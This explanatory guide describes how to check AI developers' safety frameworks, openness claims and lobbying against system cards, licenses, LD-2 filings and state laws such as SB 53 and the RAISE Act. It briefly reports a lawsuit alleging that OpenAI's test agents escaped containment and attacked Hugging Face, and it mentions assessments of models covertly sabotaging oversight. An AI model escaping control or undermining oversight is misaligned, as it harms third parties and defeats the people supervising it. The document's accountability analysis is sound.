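# Checking AI companies' safety and openness claims against their releases, licenses and lobbying records

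## What AI companies publish and what the public record holds

AI developers publish policies on how they test models for severe risks, promise governments that they will disclose what they find, call some of their models open, and tell legislators what regulation they would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States all do some of this, as do Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Zhipu AI. With some patience, outsiders can compare many of these statements with the public record, which shows when a model was released, which documents, if any, came with it, what its license allows, and what the company's lobbyists reported to Congress around the same time.

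### The claims

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it), and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The document set no penalty for breaking the commitments, but researchers have since scored the companies on how well they have kept them.

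The promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was narrower and is easier to check. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI, agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at set danger levels. Four more have joined since. Anthropic had published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, so by that count eight signatories had not published one.

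A framework links a threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a consequence. The threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company must act. The evaluation is the test the company uses to decide whether a model has reached that level. The safeguard is what the company must then add, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security around the model's weights. The consequence is what happens if the safeguard is missing, which is usually that the company does not release the model.

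For example, under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI evaluates its models for this capability and does not deploy a model that reaches the threshold until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In July 2025, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, had reached the threshold, but it treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards.

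Much of that chain rests on the company's own judgment. An outsider can check whether OpenAI classified a model as High, when it did so, and which safeguards it listed. It is much harder to check whether those safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, because the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI. Frameworks also vary in what they promise. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine, though not the same nine. OpenAI writes "We do not deploy", while xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", although METR credits xAI with conditions for halting a deployment.

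Claims about openness are shorter, often a single word. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, even if the license restricts their use or the developer withholds other materials. Open source is a stronger claim, that the terms let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. There is dispute over what else a developer must disclose to earn that label, especially about its training data. Policy statements are even less precise. A chief executive may tell a Senate committee that the company welcomes regulation, or a blog post may endorse "sensible" rules. Such statements can be checked only against what the company and its trade groups told officials about a particular bill.

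### The records

The main record for checking safety claims is the system card, sometimes called a model card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Release notes are the company's dated announcements and change logs. System cards and release notes make up most of the release record, the dated evidence of when a model became available, to whom and with what documents. Openness claims can be checked against the license file, the legal text that comes with downloadable weights.

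Policy claims can be checked against LD-2 reports, which registered lobbyists file with the US Congress every quarter and which list the issues lobbied on, the institutions contacted and the money involved. Other sources are letters to legislators and dockets, the public files of government or court proceedings, which include comments, letters and motions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) recorded that when California was debating its frontier AI bill in 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote jointly to the bill's author to oppose it unless amended, and the Consumer Technology Association urged the governor to veto it.

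| Record | Who writes it | Who can check it | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Anyone can read it; only the developer, and testers it admits, can rerun most of the tests | In California, up to $1 million per violation for large developers, on catastrophic risk or framework compliance; elsewhere mostly general law on deceptive business practices |
| Release notes | The developer | Anyone, using web archives, download pages and press reports | As for system cards |
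| License file | The developer | Anyone | None specific, since a license sets terms and does not report facts; misdescribing it may count as deceptive advertising |
| LD-2 report | The company, or the lobbying firm it hires | Anyone can read it; officers of the House and Senate review filings, and the Government Accountability Office audits a sample | A civil fine of up to $200,000 for a knowing violation; up to five years in prison for a knowing and corrupt one |
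| Docket | Companies, trade groups, agencies, parties to a case | Anyone, except for sealed or confidential parts | Up to five years in prison for a knowing and material falsehood to a federal agency; perjury law for sworn statements in court |

The heaviest penalties apply to lobbying and agency filings, which contain little about whether a model is safe. System cards contain far more, but before 2026 no American law dealt specifically with false statements in them. Because a company writes both its framework and its system cards, agreement between them is worth knowing about but is weaker evidence than agreement with a record that someone else made.

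States can use general deception law to challenge AI companies' safety claims. In mid-November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment. In July those agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

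### Which promises have legal force

The largest change came on January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. It covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The definition does not mention nationality. According to the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside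 evaluators. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a prohibited statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

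A company that ignores its framework now risks a fine, where it once risked embarrassment, but it still writes the framework itself. California requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The state does not set the thresholds, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could violate. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would normally fall outside that definition. Developers must send the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal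 use of their models. These are some of the most informative documents, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymized yearly totals on incidents.

SB 53 remains in force. President Trump targeted state AI laws in a 2025 executive order, and a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, has prompted state lawmakers to warn against federal pre-emption, StateScoop reported in *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The draft has no legal effect yet, but an enacted federal statute could override SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, an accusation OpenAI disputes, and made a further allegation in September 2026 over the Astra models, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s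 AI safety law with latest model releases*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 no company can have broken its framework rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its core duties and its ban on false statements follow those in California's law almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires more in places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, must report a critical incident within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), and faces a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Large developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them, giving outsiders an official record of which companies accept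 that the law covers them. Registration has opened, and on November 17, 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets no later date for its ban on false statements. But developers don't have to publish and follow a framework until January 1, 2028, when the act also begins to require a yearly independent audit, which no other state does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may hold a financial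 interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The reports would still provide a regular public record of compliance that the company did not write.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, signatories should define measurable risk tiers for each model that poses systemic risk, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up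 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission can also fine providers for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request.

### The order of work

A comparison of claim and record goes through six steps. OpenAI's promise about biological risk can serve as the example.

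1. State the claim as a sentence with an actor, an act and a trigger. "OpenAI will not release a model it has classified as High in biology until safeguards are in place" can be checked. "OpenAI takes biological risk seriously" cannot.
2. Find the version in force, meaning the text that applied on the day of the release. OpenAI adopted Version 2 of its framework in April 2025, so a model from March 2025 has to meet the older text.
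3. Find the record. Here that means the system card and independent evidence of the release date.
4. Compare them clause by clause. If the card reports a High classification, lists the safeguards and appeared no later than the model, the two match on paper. Whether the safeguards work is a separate question.
5. Seek the company's reply. It may point to a document the outsider missed, or read the clause differently. In California the reply can also matter legally, because of the exception for reasonable statements in good faith.
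6. Grade the conclusion by what the record can bear. A missing test result shows that the company did not publish one. It takes further evidence to show that the company never ran the test.

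## Turning a public statement into a claim that can be checked

A statement is a claim rather than a slogan if it specifies an actor, an act and a trigger. To judge whether a company kept its word, an outsider usually also needs to know the scope, deadline, strength and consequence. If one of these is missing, a promise that looks firm can still have no effect.

### The parts of a commitment

The actor is the company or officer who has to act. The action is what they have to do, preferably something that leaves a trace, like publishing a test result rather than "considering" one. The scope is the models, risks or uses the promise covers. The trigger is the event that makes the action due, and the deadline is how long the company then has. The strength depends mostly on the verb, with "must" and "will" the strongest, then "aim to", then "may". The consequence is what happens if the promise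 is broken, such as a report to the board.

The conditions that trigger a commitment need the closest reading, because companies often decide for themselves whether those conditions have been met. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to an outside review whenever one of its Risk Reports (periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk) covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly because of automated research. A report is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the company's oversight trust judges that the redactions would prevent an outside reader from assessing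 the report's conclusions. Outsiders can check whether a public review appeared, but whether one was required depends on these two judgments, both made inside the company.

After writing down the parts of the statement, the checker should make two short lists, one of what would show that the company kept its promise and one of what would show that it broke it. If nothing could go on the second list, the statement can't be checked. Both lists should be finished before the checker opens the record, because a reader who has already seen it can treat almost any document as fulfillment if sympathetic to the company, or almost any gap as a breach if hostile.

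### Two sentences taken apart

Anthropic writes in its policy, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. In the introduction to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI writes, "We build for safety at every step and share our learnings", the same words it had used a year earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

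| Part | Anthropic's sentence on Risk Reports | OpenAI's sentence on safety and learnings |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Action | Publish a report whose contents the policy lists | Two actions, "build for safety" and "share", neither defined |
| Scope | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones, as of a date at most 30 days before publication | "Every step" of an unnamed process; "our learnings", perhaps all, perhaps some |
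| Trigger | The passage of time | None |
| Deadline | Six months after the last report | None |
| Strength | "Will" | Present tense: a description of what OpenAI does |
| Consequence | None in the sentence | None |
| Evidence that would show it kept | A public report in time, with a recent enough coverage date | For "share", a single published finding; for "build", nothing definite |
| Evidence that would show it broken | No public report after six months | Only complete silence |

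Even Anthropic's sentence is open to interpretation. A report published after two months would break its literal wording but leave nobody worse off, so a sensible checker decides in advance to ignore the lower limit. The six months could also be measured between coverage dates or publication dates. Publication dates are the more natural reading, since the promise is about publishing.

Anthropic describes its February 2026 report as the first under version 3 of the policy, which it released on February 24, so the second was due by about August 24. The second report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It was therefore about ten days early, and it came out 30 days after the coverage date, the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the rule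 on coverage dates among the changes since February, so the August report has to meet the policy as it stood in August. The next report is due by February 14, 2027.

Anthropic met the deadline for its February report, but in August it disclosed that the assessment had left out the platforms on which contractors rate its models, and that filters against biological weapons had been off there. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the company thinks the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. A checker who tested only whether the report met its deadline would have marked it as a success.

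OpenAI never promised to test every internal version of a model. A critic who reads "every step" in its sentence that way, and then finds a version OpenAI did not test, would be wrong to accuse the company of breaking its word. It is better to look for a narrower sentence in the same document, which has sections on model reporting and on responding to critical safety incidents, or in the Preparedness Framework, whose promise about High models can be checked. If there is no narrower sentence, the checker should record that the statement can't be tested.

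Anthropic writes such sentences too. It says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, which no outsider can measure. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't reach them. Outsiders can partly check this second statement because Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its goals. They can see whether a goal has become less ambitious, but they can't tell from the log whether the company tried hard enough to avoid the change.

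The more precise statement may have less legal force. OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It says the policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that the company addresses the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It is therefore uncertain whether a late Risk Report would break any law.

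### Five verdicts

Labeling every promise either kept or broken gives bad answers, because many promises are not yet due, have left no public trace, or no longer exist. Five verdicts cover most cases.

A promise is *kept* when the evidence on the first list appears in time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. These reports assess the danger that a model might covertly undermine people's work or oversight. Anthropic (2026) published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Because the promise has no end date, the verdict covers only Opus 4.6, and the next model the promise applies to will need its own check.

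A promise is *broken* if the company did not take the promised action when it was due, however small the lapse. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit in its policy. It said that the delay had let its teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities, that the risk was minimal, and that the new policy would extend the interval to six months. Even if all of that is true, Anthropic broke the promise. The public knows about the delay because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that reports its own lapses will receive more "broken" verdicts than one that does not, which is a reason not to rank companies by counting them.

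*Not triggered* means that the promise's condition has not occurred or that the case lies outside its scope. Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 set a threshold, AI R&D-4, at roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The verdict should therefore record whose finding it rests on, and the date. On November 19, 2026, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). Before marking the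 promise of outside review as "not triggered", a checker would have to establish which part.

Some promises are precise but still *not verifiable from public evidence*. Anthropic says it will share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. The promise specifies who will do what and gives a number, but nobody outside the company can count the recipients. An employee could speak up, and Anthropic also promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the clause does not commit it to publishing the findings. Rating the promise "not verifiable" does not mean Anthropic broke it, and the company may be keeping it exactly.

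The last verdict is *withdrawn before it fell due*. OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). The new rule permitted the release of ChatGPT agent that July, although OpenAI treated the model as High. The release might also have met the old rule, which counted the risk remaining after safeguards, but OpenAI no longer had to show that it did.

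Anthropic gave up a larger promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. The rewrite dropped that as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Whether or not that reason is persuasive, the company now binds itself to less, and a record that only marks promises as "kept" or "broken" would miss the change.

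### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested every signatory against all eight commitments that began in July 2023. The companies promised to red-team their models (test them by trying to make them misbehave), secure model weights, report publicly, share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-made sound and images, research risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

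None of these commitments is a yes-or-no question as written, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each taken from the original wording. One sentence about "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children became four indicators. The researchers then wrote criteria for each indicator. For example, only Google and Inflection scored on trust and safety, which required a company to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

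The researchers judged 16 companies on 30 indicators each, for a total of 480 judgments. They accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by December 31, 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected policies, model cards, papers and blog posts, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

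Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the other 117. They call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. Roughly half the final scores were positive, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame ambiguous wording and uneven documentation, which suggests that even people who had read the same promises closely often could not tell whether a company had met them. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so some tests were not fixed until after they had seen evidence. But they published a justification for every score, so anyone who disagrees with a score can redo it.

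OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The mean was 53.3%. The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. The scores reflect what companies had published by the end of 2024, about models that have since been superseded.

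| Commitment | Yes/no indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The study's mean varies between 52% and 54% across versions, so citations should name the version used. The figures here come from the results and tables of the second preprint version. In the abstract published with the conference proceedings in October 2025, Wang and colleagues give a mean of 52%, and 17% for the security of model weights. The discrepancy in the weight-security figure is due to Palantir. The researchers list it in their text among eleven companies that scored zero, but give it full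 marks in their tables. The average is 16.7% if Palantir is counted as zero and 22.9% if it is counted as 100%.

The larger problem is how to interpret a zero, which means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company with an excellent program for detecting insider threats would score zero for it if it had never described the program publicly. Under the five verdicts, most of the zeros are "not verifiable from public evidence", but the overall percentage counts them together with the real failures. The 64% for public reporting is more informative, because companies had promised to publish the documents that were missing.

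The researchers defend scoring companies on what they disclose. They argue that the commitments were high-profile and public, and the companies had spoken in favor of transparency, so it is fair to expect them to publish evidence of what they did. Using only the companies' own publications also treats them alike, because each controls its score by deciding what to release. Even on weight security, where secrecy is easiest to justify, at least one company met each indicator, which suggests that others could safely disclose more, though the researchers accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. These arguments are a good defense of the study as a measure of accountability. They are a weaker defense of using it to answer the question in its title, whether companies "make good" on their commitments, because public documents often can't show that.

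A positive score can also mislead. Most companies that make no sound or image models got all four points for marking such content, because they had nothing to mark. Those four points are worth 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company also did something that conflicted with that step.

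Companies and researchers sometimes read the same promise differently. Meta said that it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public, and credited Meta's published material under public reporting instead. Salesforce cited its program of rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point for it because the company did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, gives other examples of wording that allowed loose readings. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety efforts, said that a rewards program which "excludes many issues with models arguably complies". He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test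 whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did assess autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor. When the companies signed, nobody had written down a criterion for whether such an assessment counts as red-teaming for self-replication.

The scope clause can weaken a commitment more than any of this. In the July 2023 text, the companies limited their commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and most new flagship models will exceed it as models improve. If it means the day a model is released, the commitments cover only a model more powerful than every other on that day, and a company whose models are always a little behind the best never has to red-team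 them. The September 2023 version compares a new model with the company's own best, so it can cover that company's models too. But it leaves out a smaller, cheaper model used by millions of people if the company already has a stronger one.

Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it had passed either threshold. A developer whose best model trailed GPT-4 could correctly answer that the July text never required it to red-team anything, so its zeros for red-teaming would belong under "not triggered".

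## Finding which version of a safety framework was in force

Companies revise their safety frameworks so often that a reader can easily check a release against the wrong version. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Meta and xAI have both renamed their frameworks, so a search for the old title may find only the old text. Some companies have also replaced a file without changing its version number.

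### Collecting and comparing the versions

The search starts with the company's own framework page and any version history on it, then moves to its announcement posts, and then to copies of its pages in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores dated captures of websites. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed this order in *Silent Revision* (2026) to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Zhu never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering, and used outside trackers to find possible versions but never as the only evidence for one.

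One such tracker is Watchtower, a dashboard where the Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Watchtower also covers violations. The group itself judges whether an edit or a release violates a policy, so a checker should use the dashboard to learn where and when a text changed, then read the files.

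Anyone checking a framework should save each file as downloaded, with its address, the date and a hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. Two people whose hashes match have the same file, but files with different hashes may still have identical wording. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or address, and most of the differences were trivial. For example, Google DeepMind had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft had repaired garbled text.

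By March 28, Meta had replaced the text of its Frontier AI Framework 1.1, dated February 3, 2025, without changing the version number. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equaled the best existing ones, and changed the condition for withholding a release from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Zhu's article counts two of the nine replacements as material, but the table behind it places both material differences in this file. An archive capture shows only that a text was online by a certain date, so the checker should record "by March 28", not "on March 28".

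A comparison program can then mark every difference between two versions. A marked-up copy that the company itself publishes is called a redline. The program works well for small revisions, but after a complete rewrite it marks almost everything, and it is better to look for each old commitment in the new text.

Some commitments will have moved to companion documents, and the version of those in force at the time also has to be established. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can read its account of the changes but can't check it. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a goal on internal red-teaming, with the dates on which the company set it, met it and removed it from the current list.

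The last step is to find the latest version that had taken effect by the date of the act being checked, usually a release. If the company changed the text in the weeks before that date, the checker should keep the older version too.

### How much companies disclose about their revisions

Zhu's study measures how much a reader would miss by relying on a company's own changelog. Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one labeled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by those seven, comparing each version with the next.

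Zhu treats any statement that binds the company to a practice as a commitment, whether its wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Present-tense descriptions, such as "we test", count at full strength. Zhu then classifies each commitment in the old version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document, and any commitment without a predecessor as added. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the company had promised to cover every item on it, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

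For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's changelog or announcement alone. The change is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partly announced* if the company identified the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change. It is *silent* if the company did not identify even the class. Two rates follow:

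strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
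| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemized | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemized | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
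| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

In Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, for example, 31 of the 86 material changes were partly announced and 27 were silent. The strict rate counts both groups (58/86, or 67%), while the lenient rate counts only the silent changes (27/86, or 31%).

One of the 31 is about what triggers a full assessment of a model. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised one whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms). In its post about version 3.0, the company gave the new schedule, a Risk Report every three to six months, but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

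One of the 27 is a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, the only entry was cyber operations, which Anthropic promised to keep assessing. Anthropic did not mention in its account that the list was gone. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about cyberattacks, although Anthropic may still test for them.

Anthropic is also the only one of these companies that publishes redlines. It has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully cover two of them. Anthropic described the revision as "mostly clarificatory in nature", while Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings.

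Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted, those 230 make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu's rule for mixed changes also raises the 75% figure slightly. Without the mixed cases, it is 70%.

Companies were also less open about weakenings. Under the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies alluded to weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but were less likely to say what had changed when they weakened one. In a typical example, Microsoft's changelog listed "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, when the company had moved from discussing improvements every six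 months to at least every twelve.

### How far to trust these figures

Models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first coding and served as second coders. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. The second coders agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which were announced. Their agreement on announcements scored 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

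Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced. But when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate changed more, falling from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, though it also depends on how changes are counted. It drops to 49% if all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change and one announcement covers them all.

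Eight revisions by six companies are too few to show which kind of account works best. Narrative accounts left 70% of changes unannounced and itemized ones 61%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is better supported, since it appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve very few changes. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two commitments. The significance test Zhu applies to the pooled numbers also wrongly treats changes made in the same revision as independent.

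Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences that changed. The motive matters little to a checker, who needs to read both texts either way.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic had softened its original promise to pause well before it rewrote the policy in 2026. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. This is partly true, because a narrower commitment to pause survived. Under version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard (protection against theft by attackers other than states)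 but did not yet meet it, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies if even one close rival has weak safeguards. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is also where the old commitment would have hurt Anthropic most.

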